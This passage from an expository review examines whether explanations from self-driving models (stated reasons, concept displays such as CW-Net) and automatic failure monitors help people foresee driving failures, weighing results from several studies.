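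After seeing two videos of the fault, four of the five students with fixed clips had considered the right trigger, but three of the five later rejected it for a vaguer one. They could not ask for the clips that would have shown which idea was right. The eight students with the search tool could look for cars in lane 2 that were not above another car, and for cars above another car in a different lane. Six of them revised their first idea, and four of those improved on it.

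The students were again diagnosing a fault, because they knew that one existed and could see it in the recordings. Like any choice of clips, the search covers only what the agent has already done. Participants in the first study of Amitai and colleagues said they wanted to see how the car reacted to obstacles on the road or emergency vehicles, but the menus did not offer those situations.

### Driving models that state their reasons

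Many recent driving models generate a written reason before they generate a path. They first generate text c from the input x, which includes the camera images and the car's recent motion. They then generate a path a from both c and x, with probability p(a | c, x). Because x is also available in the second step, the path can depend on the images and very little on the text.

A passenger can use such text as a forecast only if it is true of the scene and matches what the car is about to do. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked both by hand for 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the text misdescribed the scene. The planned path did not match 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, which left 74 of the 150 outputs, just under half, with a reliable reason and a matching path. The scenes were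 chosen for variety, so the share on an ordinary drive could be quite different.

The explanations' reliability varied with the manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues accepted 61 of 75 reasons involving lane-keeping, but only 16 of 42 involving lane changes and three of eight involving yielding. The explanations were least reliable in some of the situations where a passenger would most want to know what the car will do.

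A mismatch between reason and path can be a warning. Among the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. Someone who treated every mismatch as a sign of danger would catch seven of the nine unsafe paths (a hit rate of 0.78) and wrongly flag 19 of the 91 safe ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.21). But they would need to see the planned path and know that the reason was reliable. Nine unsafe paths are also too few for a precise estimate.

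Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, also tested whether the text influences the path. They rewrote the stated decision, for example changing left to right, and had the model recompute the path from the same images. They then measured how much farther this moved the path than a harmless rewording did. The table shows their results on one set of real driving scenes.

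| Model | Path went the stated way, left or right | Extra shift after the rewrite | Shift relative to blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 0.26 m | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.48 m | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.64 m | 19% |

The model whose text best described its direction also had the path that depended least on the decision in the text. On these scenes, deleting AutoVLA's text moved its path by 0.67 metres, much more than changing the decision did. On a second set of scenes, AutoVLA went in the direction its text stated in 187 of 202 cases.

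The low agreement figures for the Alpamayo models may overstate the problem. Manalu and colleagues checked only which side the path ended on, but a car that edges left on a road bending right can still finish to the right of where it was first pointing. Yu and colleagues note that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. Their own test found much better agreement for Alpamayo 1.5, though it included speed as well as direction and counted only reliable reasons.

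Tests in the CARLA simulator gave similar results. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. When they inserted text that had accompanied braking, ORION planned to cover 0.44 metres less over three seconds, on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice as much, so the text influenced the car's planned driving but not through its meaning.

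Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead when the road was empty, the model drove about 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. CARLA's graphics were unfamiliar to the model, which may have made it rely on text more than it would on a real road.

On a familiar road, if a car nearly always follows the path its text describes, the text may be a good enough forecast for a passenger even if it plays no part in the decision. But in that case the text and the path are separate responses to the same images, and nothing guarantees that they will still agree in an unfamiliar scene.

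Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested this on 66 real driving scenes to which an image generator had added hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists. As judged by the AI model Gemini, Alpamayo 1.5's text responded appropriately in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%. Both responded for the same reason in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. In one scene, the text said the car would yield to a cyclist, but the planned path steered without slowing down, so a passenger who read the text would have had less reason to brake.

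The same study trained a different model with rewards for consistent reasoning, which raised the combined figure to 7.6%. That is about five scenes, only about two more than Alpamayo. The painted images may also have confused the models in ways that a real fire would not.

Wrong text from a driving model can sometimes be a useful sign of trouble. On a quiet suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that were not there, and got stuck in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. A passenger who read about an animal that was not there would have had good reason to expect trouble, as would someone who saw SimLingo name a non-existent vehicle in Fail2Drive. The text only helps as a warning if the passenger can see the road and does not simply believe what it says.

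These four studies measured what the models wrote and did, but none asked passengers to predict a failure from the text. Tambwekar and Gombolay's results are a reason for caution, because their participants liked simplified text but predicted better with a tree, even though the text was completely accurate.

### How little of this tests unfamiliar scenes

None of the experiments with altered scenes, decision trees, searchable clips or sentences about rewards asked people to predict whether an agent would fail in a kind of situation it had not been trained on. Singh and colleagues put their agents in changed surroundings, but asked people what caused each failure only after it had happened. Vamshi and Yang and Frost and colleagues asked for predictions in unfamiliar scenes, but the explanations they tested were prototypes and example clips.

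Research on other kinds of AI gives little reason to assume that the missing experiments would turn out well. In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict how a system would answer questions about photographs and whether it would be right. Existing explanations, including highlighted parts of the photograph, did not help with either task. Seeing the system's actual answer after each guess, with no explanation, did help. A safety driver gets similar feedback on every ordinary drive, but rarely about unfamiliar situations.

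Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) included unfamiliar cases in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-Distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*. With an AI's advice, people judged such things as whether a defendant would reoffend or what job a short biography described. Some could also change the inputs and see how the AI's prediction changed. This group found the AI's help more useful than people with fixed explanations did, but their decisions improved little, and the interactive explanations may have reinforced their existing biases. Unlike a safety driver, participants had to make the decision themselves rather than forecast when the AI would be wrong.

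## A road test of explanations built into the planner

In the experiments described so far, people judged agents from pictures and recordings and lost nothing if they were wrong. A safety driver in a moving car has less time and more at stake. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, gave such a driver a live display of the reasons behind the car's planned path. They published their method, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. An early version of the paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), describes the mechanism and three tests on a closed course.

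CW-Net builds on PW-Net, which compares a scene with stored examples. Instead of single examples, CW-Net uses named types of situation, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".

### How the concepts enter the decision

The planner in these tests does not receive camera images. A separate perception system first turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, s, which covers the car itself, other road users, the map and the route. The original planner then works in four steps:

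1. A scene encoder H turns s into a list of numbers, h.
2. A generator G proposes k candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder E combines the scene with each path, which gives zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer R scores each combination, rᵢ = R(zᵢ), and the car follows the path with the highest score.

The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. A path scores highly if it resembles what a human driver would do.

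CW-Net replaces the last step. A classifier C turns each zᵢ into scores for a set of named concepts, cᵢ = C(zᵢ), and a new reward layer R′ ranks the paths from those scores alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ) = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ))).

The classifier learned from scenes labelled with concepts, and the new reward layer learned to prefer the paths the original planner had chosen. The rest of the network stayed fixed during training. The labelled dataset contained 130 million scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

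In an invented example, a vehicle has stopped ahead and the planner has three candidate paths. The reward layer multiplies the first concept's score by 3 and subtracts the second concept's score.

| Candidate path | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to another vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at the same speed | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Slow down a little | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
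| Brake to a stop | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.20 |

The car brakes, and the display shows the scores for the path it chose, 80% and 20%.

The explanation is faithful because the reward layer receives only the concept scores. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) contrasts this with explanations in ordinary language, which can be easy to understand but inaccurate. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the paper's two senior authors.

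The display shows the driver only part of how the car decided to brake. The car braked because the third row of the table beat the other two, but the driver sees only the third row. The display doesn't show how the reward layer weighs each concept, so the driver has to assume that a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" favours braking. It also doesn't show what in the scene produced the score. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes with a certain label, but not why the network treats them as similar. They suggest combining concepts with stored examples and showing the driver both.

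All the candidate paths start from the same scene, so if the concept scores described only the scene, the formula would give every path the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. The scores must therefore also carry some information about the paths. This makes sense for "close to another vehicle", since one path may pass nearer to a parked car than another. It is less clear what it means for "approaching stopped vehicle" to score 0.50 for one path and 0.80 for another when the stopped vehicle is the same. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in models of this general kind. A leaking score still helps determine the decision, but a driver who takes its name literally may misread it.

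### Good driving scores, weak concept scores

Adding the concept layer hardly changed how well the planner drove. In closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark, every measure stayed within 1% of the original planner's. The original was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge but slightly weak at setting off from a standstill. As with PW-Net, similar averages do not guarantee the same choices in unfamiliar scenes, but any difference matters less when the wrapped planner does the driving.

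The classifier was much less impressive. In the 2024 version, it averaged 23% precision and 77% recall on held-out data. Precision is the share of a concept's detections that are right, and recall is another name for the hit rate. If these averages described a single concept present in 100 of 1,000 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of those 100 and wrongly report it in about 258 of the other 900.

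A wrong score can still faithfully explain what the car did. If the classifier detects a stopped vehicle on an empty road and the car brakes as a result, the display shows the true reason for the mistaken stop. But someone who watched the display for an hour would see many concepts light up for no visible reason, usually without anything going wrong, and might learn to ignore them.

MIT News says the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 23%. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which covers the *Nature* version, notes that the supplementary results still show classification errors.

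### Three tests on a closed course

An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, and a support engineer and a researcher rode along. The driver drove by hand between tests and switched on self-driving mode at the start of each one. A screen showed a map of the detected objects, the planned path in green and the concept scores as percentages.

At one location, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone for pedestrians. The driver thought the zone was causing the stops. But the score for "close to another vehicle" was high, which suggested that the cause was some parked cars nearby. The driver took the wheel, moved the car farther away from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car set off.

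Moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone, so this check doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Leaving the car in place and moving the parked cars would have separated them better. The recordings give some further support for the parked cars as the cause. Kenny and colleagues fitted the concept score against the car's speed across their tests, and the fit accurately predicted when the car stopped and started here. But this test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept scores ran in parallel with the decision and did not feed into it, so the design did not guarantee a faithful display. The parked cars are still the likely cause, but the only evidence for this is the driver's check and the correlation with speed.

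At another spot, the car reliably braked to a stop beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although the road ahead was empty. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place, and its concept score and speed followed almost the same curves. After aligning the runs in time, Kenny and colleagues measured distances of 1.12 between the concept curves and 1.6 between the speed curves, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

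The car still stopped after the cone was removed, so the cone was not necessary for the stop. That alone did not prove that a phantom vehicle was responsible, but in this system the concept scores determined the path, and across the tests the car tended to slow when this score rose above 50%. After that, the team knew to expect a stop with or without the cone. Tomov writes that the explanation eventually helped the researchers resolve the fault.

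The third test differed from the others because the car seemed to be doing everything right. The driver switched on self-driving mode, at a speed of their choice, while approaching a cyclist who might be crossing, swaying or standing still. In the first round the car stopped safely every time, and the driver assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. Over time the driver noticed this and became more cautious. Early on, the driver switched on self-driving while moving fast and far from the cyclist, but later did so from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

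A later analysis explained the low score. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit them. A separate, rule-based safety system overrode the planner and stopped the car. The driver's caution was justified, but the car's behaviour alone could not have prompted it. The Uber car in Tempe was driving without such a backup.

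Of the three tests, this one gives the best evidence about foresight, but it has two weaknesses. First, no second driver repeated the runs without a display, so part of the change in speed could have come from practice or from wanting to try something different. Second, the display describes the planner, but a passenger cares about the whole car, which never failed. Someone who ignored the display and predicted a safe stop every time would have been right, while someone who took the low score to mean that the car would hit the cyclist would have been wrong.

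A low score is also ambiguous on its own. The planner might have registered the cyclist under another concept, such as a stopped vehicle, and braked for that. Ruling this out required engineers with access to the planner's inputs and planned paths. But the driver could slow down without knowing any of this, and slowing down does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

### Online participants and the driver's wrong beliefs

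To test whether other people would react as the driver had, Kenny and colleagues replayed the three sequences of events to 120 people online. One group read the CW-Net explanation for each event, and the other read a generic explanation so that both groups had something to think about. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, incorrect belief.

Average agreement was 3.37 (SD 1.63) with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 (SD 0.89) with the generic one. The difference of about 1.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 1.58) is very large by the standards of psychology, and chance is unlikely to explain it (p < 0.001).

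The size of the effect is less surprising given the question participants were asked. A person who has just read that the car stopped because it was close to another vehicle will be less inclined to agree that it stopped because of a drop-off zone. The driver's first belief was also wrong in all three events, so a participant who distrusted every first impression would have done perfectly. Adding a few events in which the obvious explanation was right and the display confirmed it would show whether the concepts help people tell good explanations from bad ones or only make them doubt whatever the driver thought.

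Giving up a wrong belief can improve predictions, but how much depends on what replaces it. The cyclist test gives people a rule that applies to new situations, because a planner with no input for cyclists will ignore them on every road. Knowing about the phantom vehicle provides no such rule, because the display never showed what the network was mistaking for a vehicle. Suppose the car brakes for phantoms at five of 20 new places. Someone who blames cones will flag the places with cones. Someone who knows about the phantoms knows that such stops happen, but not where. If both must answer before the car arrives, the second person may do no better than the first. The concept score could still help at the last moment, since it peaked shortly before the car stopped.

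The track tests did include two predictions about behaviour that could have failed. If the parked cars were the cause, moving away from them should have let the car set off, and it did. If the cone was not the cause, removing it should have changed nothing, and nothing changed. But both predictions were about when a car would stop or start, not about a dangerous mistake.

Later studies came closer to testing prediction. The Rundown describes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, which tested whether the explanations helped people anticipate the car's behaviour. Another study, on situational awareness, analysed responses from 99 people who passed attention checks. It used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The researchers reported that the explanations improved people's predictions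 in both studies, including predictions of surprising events in the second. MIT News calls the improvement significant, but neither article reports its size or how often people with the explanations wrongly expected something to happen.

Speed and steering are a tougher comparison than generic text, because people can already use them to predict some of what a car is about to do. But a human drove the car in the Las Vegas recordings, so if participants predicted how that car would move, they were predicting a human driver's behavior using concepts from a planner that was not in control. The concepts could still have helped by drawing attention to a cyclist or a stopped vehicle, but accurate labels from any program that describes traffic could have done the same. A third group given such labels would show how much people gained from knowing about the planner itself.

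An event can also surprise passengers without being a failure, as when a car rightly brakes suddenly for a pedestrian. To measure whether people can foresee failures, the study would need to mix runs in which the planner made mistakes with equally surprising runs in which it did not.

### Were the situations unfamiliar to the planner?

The events surprised the driver, but they were not necessarily out-of-distribution. Parked cars, traffic cones and cyclists are all common on city streets. How rare they were in the planner's 80 hours of training varies by event.

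The cyclist event looks least like a distribution shift. A planner that has no input for cyclists would ignore them even if it had trained on thousands of scenes with cyclists. In the terms used by Wibowo and colleagues, neither the world nor the sensors had changed between training and use, and the planner lacked information about cyclists in both. The 2024 paper also suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the method meant to compensate for rare concepts may not have worked. Either could have contributed to the low score, but the missing input is enough to explain it, and more recordings would not have added that input.

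The phantom vehicle is a better candidate for a failure caused by unfamiliar surroundings. Kenny and colleagues think the planner had matched the scene with training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle". The closed course may have looked different enough from the training roads to produce a false match, though with such low precision, false matches were probably common in familiar places too. Unfamiliar surroundings may also have contributed to the stop near the parked cars, but the planner's known trouble in setting off may have had more to do with it.

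None of the three events therefore tests what a driver would learn from CW-Net about a truly new object. CW-Net's list of concepts is fixed in advance, and a hay bale in the road would have no concept of its own. The percentages might all be low, which would resemble the cyclist test, in which the driver could see something important ahead but no matching concept on the screen. Or the hay bale might raise the score for a stopped vehicle, which could be reassuring because the car would probably brake.

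That kind of mismatch is the most promising way for CW-Net to help in unfamiliar situations, because it relies on the driver to recognise the object. But it is harder for the driver than the cyclist test was. When "close to cyclist" doesn't appear beside a real cyclist, the mismatch is easy to interpret, whereas a driver who sees a hay bale has to know which of the existing concepts should respond to it. A researcher could test this on the same track by placing objects in the car's path that the planner had never encountered, some of which it avoids and some of which it doesn't, and asking the driver to predict each outcome. MIT News mentions extending CW-Net to more concepts as future work, which would reduce the number of objects without a label but never eliminate them.

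### How much weight the tests can bear

Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional, including its chief executive, Laura Major. The company supplied the car and the planner, and some of the online participants were its own experts. Motional could also benefit from the work, since Tomov writes that technology like CW-Net could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency. But the paper also reports that a Motional planner braked for a vehicle that did not exist and planned paths through a cyclist, which a company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to publish.

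Tomov explains that the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". In the 2024 paper, the researchers say that its shortcomings gave them a chance to study explanations of undesirable behaviour, and that explanations should be especially useful for planners still in development. This is a fair defence of the tests as a demonstration, but a missing input for cyclists is a basic fault that a review of the planner's inputs could have caught before the road tests. The faults left in a mature planner are likely to be rarer and more specific, and a display with a handful of broad concepts may not reveal them.

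The researchers also chose which events to report, and they describe three notable situations in which the explanations proved beneficial. These are good examples of how a concept display can help, but they don't show how often it helps or how often it leads a driver to look for a problem that isn't there. The researchers could measure both with a log of every test drive that recorded each warning the driver took from the display and what the car did next.

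The Rundown reports that CW-Net's developers describe it on their project page as a proof of concept, which they tested in limited scenarios and with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a display in a production car must not distract the driver. On a closed course, the driver could watch a percentage over many runs and get used to it, but a driver in traffic who looks down to read it may miss the moment when the car needs help.

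## Predicting failures in real time, with wrong explanations and with automatic warnings

In most of the experiments described so far, people could take their time making a prediction. A driver supervising a car in traffic may have only a few seconds, and the explanation on the display may be wrong. How well the driver copes depends partly on what they assume about the car before seeing any explanation.

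### What people assume without help

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animated overhead videos of traffic and had them write about a blue car in response to four prompts: what the car did, why it took these actions to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Half the writers read that it was a self-driving car, and the other half read that it was a car. Another 382 people then rated the answers to the last three prompts.

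The writers readily attributed purposes to the car. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 138 of 361 answers (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". This count is on the high side, because the most common match was "wait to", which can be plain description. Raters preferred explanations that mentioned the car's goals or intentions, and this feature predicted their ratings better than any other. Whether the writer thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference.

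People's purposes are a good guide to what they will do, because purposes stay the same when circumstances change. Someone driving home will find another route if the usual road is closed. The same reasoning can go wrong with a policy that relies on a shortcut. An observer who sees a car steer round several construction sites, and concludes that it is avoiding obstacles, will expect it to steer round a hay bale too. But a model like PlanT 2.0, which depended on traffic cones, may drive straight into the bale.

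That last step is an inference. The animated cars had no AI model behind them, nobody had to predict what they would do next, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether purpose-based explanations help people predict what a car will do. But two results from earlier experiments are consistent with the inference. The safety driver in the CW-Net tests assumed the car was stopping for the cyclist, and many people who watched Frost and colleagues' grid-world agent succeed in one place assumed it would succeed elsewhere.

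The raters gave slightly lower marks to answers about how the scene could have been different, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for changes to the scene rather than reasons. But a statement of this kind, such as "without the cones, the car would have driven straight on", would reveal PlanT 2.0's shortcut. Gyevnar and colleagues cite research in which such explanations improved people's predictions about much simpler systems.

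### Failures that come without a warning

A partly automated car can miss a hazard and carry on without asking the driver to take over, which researchers call a silent failure. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, exposed 48 drivers to six such failures each in a moving-base simulator. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, for example behind a parked car.

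Each driver had one of four displays projected onto the view of the road: boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, both, or neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box, the planned path ran through it, or both. The experimenters imitated these failures by editing the overlays on recordings of routes they had driven by hand, so no learned system was actually failing. A takeover counted as successful if the driver braked or steered noticeably in the roughly ten seconds between the first sign of the hazard and the collision.

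The analysis covers 218 events, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 (about 85%), on average only about 1.1 seconds before the collision. They reacted about a second earlier to visible hazards than to hidden ones, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

The benefit of the displays is less clear. Drivers who saw boxes rated their own awareness higher than drivers without a display, and higher awareness went with more successful takeovers. When the analysis controlled for awareness, the displays had no significant effect of their own. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help by making drivers more aware. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so successfully avoiding a pedestrian may well have raised their ratings. With 12 drivers per display, the study could also easily have missed a medium-sized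 effect.

The two displays that included the planned path raised trust by about 16 and 21 points, where the average was 46, even though the car failed in every event. The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly. But a car can detect a vehicle and still plan to drive into it, as TransFuser++ did in Fail2Drive. Only the planned path would show that problem, and this experiment could not reveal this weakness of the boxes.

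The 85% is probably higher than it would be on the road. The drivers had already practised with one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive, whereas an owner may go months without one. The car also failed to deal with the hazard in all six test events, so a driver could succeed by braking whenever a pedestrian appeared, without predicting what the car would do. Takeovers at other times counted as errors but did not lower the success rate.

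### When the explanation is wrong

The displays in that simulator matched what the car was supposedly doing, even as it failed. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, in which the car drives well but gives a wrong explanation. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated automated car in difficult situations, such as a tyre failure or a vehicle cutting in. Each person watched nine situations three times, with identical driving but a different spoken and written explanation each time. For instance, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the first explanation was accurate, the second gave the right action but the wrong reason (braking for a cyclist), and the third got both wrong (merging right because of a cyclist).

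| Explanation | Chose to rely on the car | Comfort in relying on it (0–10) | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, right reason | 36.5% | 4.59 | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 24.3% | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 16.0% | 2.71 | 2.84 |

The differences between each row and the next are statistically significant. Confidence in the driving fell by almost half from the first row to the last, although the car drove the same way throughout. When the explanation gave the wrong action, confidence fell further if that action would have caused a crash.

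Participants gave ratings but weren't asked to predict whether the car would fail in the next scene, and it never failed, so the study can't show whether their lower confidence was a mistake. Lower confidence might be sensible in a real car. If the same network writes the explanations and drives the car, a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misperceived the scene. Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's planned paths were unsafe more often when they did not match the stated reason. But if a separate program writes the explanations, a wrong one may be unrelated to how the car drives.

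The errors were also easy to notice, because anyone could see that the explanation had called a pedestrian a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study of another kind of AI in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. The most dangerous explanation for a supervising driver may be one that describes the road correctly but gives the wrong reason for the policy's decision, such as citing a real red light that played no part in the decision to stop. Nothing in the scene would contradict it, so people would have no reason to lower their confidence.

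The evidence so far on letting people ask questions concerns a skill other than predicting failures. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 83 people dashcam videos of crashes and near-crashes and told them the car was autonomous, although people had been driving. Each participant then received a written account of the event, a chatbot that played the part of the car and could be questioned, both, or neither.

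| What people had | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 56.74 |
| Video and chatbot | 58.33 |
| Video and written account | 65.07 |
| Video, written account and chatbot | 65.07 |

The quiz measured understanding by asking about facts of the event, and the correct answers came from the same expert notes as the written account. A higher score therefore shows that people had taken in what they read. On a second quiz, about how automated cars work in general, having both the account and the chatbot gave at most a marginal benefit. Molaei and colleagues chose not to test how well people could spot the AI's wrong decisions, which they considered only a stand-in for understanding.

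One answer in the second quiz is still relevant to prediction. All the participants wrongly said that automated vehicles cannot recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them. They had just watched six crashes or near-crashes and nothing else, and may have generalised from those failures.

### How a failure monitor works

Software can also watch an agent and issue a warning when it is likely to fail. ThirdEye, which Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, tested on a simulated car, does this with the highlighted inputs that have given people only limited help with prediction. The car's network, DAVE-2, turns a camera image x into a steering angle f(x). ThirdEye then works in four steps:

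1. It makes an attention map, which gives each pixel a value for how much a small change in it would alter the steering, ∂f(x)/∂x. To smooth out noise, it averages the maps from 20 slightly disturbed copies of the image.
2. It reduces the map to one number. In one of the best versions, this is the average change in the pixel values since the previous map, because rapidly shifting attention may mean that the network is uncertain.
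3. Before the car is in use, it computes these numbers for normal driving, fits a probability curve to them and sets a threshold that 95% of them should stay below.
4. On the road, it takes the highest number in each short window of time and issues a warning if that number is above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the scores in one window are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.41. The highest score exceeds the threshold, so the driver receives a warning. A person looking at the same three maps would see coloured patches on the road and the trees but could not easily tell whether the pattern was unusual. The software can compare these maps with those from its whole record of normal driving.

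Stocco and colleagues tested a car that had learned to drive in sunshine by driving it in darkness, rain, snow and fog. They also tested versions of its network with deliberate flaws, such as wrongly labelled training data. Across these tests, the car left the track 349 times. The table compares ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an older monitor that measures only how unusual the camera image is. The figures are averages for warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

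| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: failures caught | ThirdEye: warnings that were right | SelfOracle: failures caught | SelfOracle: warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder rain, snow or fog | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Flawed network in sunshine | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| All | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle, the older monitor, in catching failures was greatest with the flawed networks, because a faulty policy can fail on an ordinary road, where SelfOracle has nothing unusual to detect in the image. In milder bad weather, SelfOracle caught failures just as well. These figures slightly overstate ThirdEye's performance, since they come from one of the best of six versions tested on the same failures.

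False alarms are the main problem. In unfamiliar weather, about two thirds of the warnings were wrong. The threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 5% in normal driving. With one-second windows, that would mean about three false alarms a minute, and a driver would soon ignore the warnings.

### Newer monitors

Later monitors use more information. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) reads the messages that pass between the parts of Baidu's Apollo driving software, including the objects it has detected, their predicted paths and the car's own plan. Messages that look normal individually may together point to a crash. With false alarms again at 5%, EvoEye caught more of the moments before a collision than the best earlier monitor, by 37.8 percentage points in simulated motorway traffic and 29.8 in simulated city traffic. Its median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds, respectively. EvoEye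 also searches for situations that it misclassifies and trains on them, but it searches only within types of scenario that engineers have defined.

Unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure, so some monitors also check for a second sign. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that warns only if the input is unfamiliar and the robot's policy is also uncertain about which action to take. The paper reports that the method predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signs. The more sensitive version might still be better where a missed failure could injure someone.

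A monitor may not need access to the network's internal numbers. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors that predict when a driving network's planned path will be, on average, more than two metres from the human driver's path. Each monitor's score is how often it ranks a random bad plan as riskier than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used the network's internal numbers scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, its navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal numbers did not detectably improve that score.

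The planned path also helps to define the error, which could have given the second monitor an unfair advantage. But Advani and colleagues found no clear benefit from the internal numbers for predicting collisions or contact with the road edge either. This suggests that a display of the speed and planned path may contain much of what is needed to predict a bad plan. However, the monitor learned from a large set of labelled examples, which a driver doesn't have, and the test was open-loop.

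Monitors can also fail in unfamiliar surroundings. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, its monitors caught 99.3% to 100% of failures. On a physical test rig, the predicted risk rose before failures but also during successful runs, when it often passed the 50% level that triggers a warning. The movements and images from the rig probably differed from those in the simulation. A car company that sets its warning threshold on familiar streets could have the same problem in a new city.

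### What a warning gives that an explanation does not

A warning score indicates when a failure may be coming, which explanations usually don't. It can be computed in milliseconds (2.49 ms for EvoEye), and the driver doesn't have to work out what a concept or highlighted pixel implies for the next few seconds. Engineers can also measure its hit and false-alarm rates before anyone relies on it, whereas an explanation's usefulness depends on who reads it.

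The warning time needed depends on who receives it. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a monitor correctly classified all 13 of a humanoid robot's side flips, five of which failed, with an average lead of 0.544 seconds, though 13 flips are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Half a second can be enough for a robot to switch to a backup movement, but a driver who has to look up, understand the scene and brake needs longer.

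A score alone does not show what is wrong. A driver who receives a warning on a clear road does not know whether to brake, steer or ignore it, and learns little that would help on the next road. Someone who knows that a car depends on cones can foresee, before setting off, that it may have trouble at an obstacle without cones, and an engineer can add such obstacles to the training data. This knowledge also helps a regulator, or a passenger deciding whether to ride, for whom a warning three seconds before a crash comes too late.

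No published experiment appears to have compared an automatic monitor with people who were given explanations, using the same runs of the same agent. The existing figures aren't directly comparable. Drivers in the silent-failure study took over in about 85% of events, and ThirdEye caught 99% of the failures in its tests, but the drivers faced pedestrians and parked cars, while ThirdEye monitored a car for leaving an empty track. ThirdEye's rate of wrong warnings is also known, but there is no matching figure for how often the drivers took over unnecessarily.
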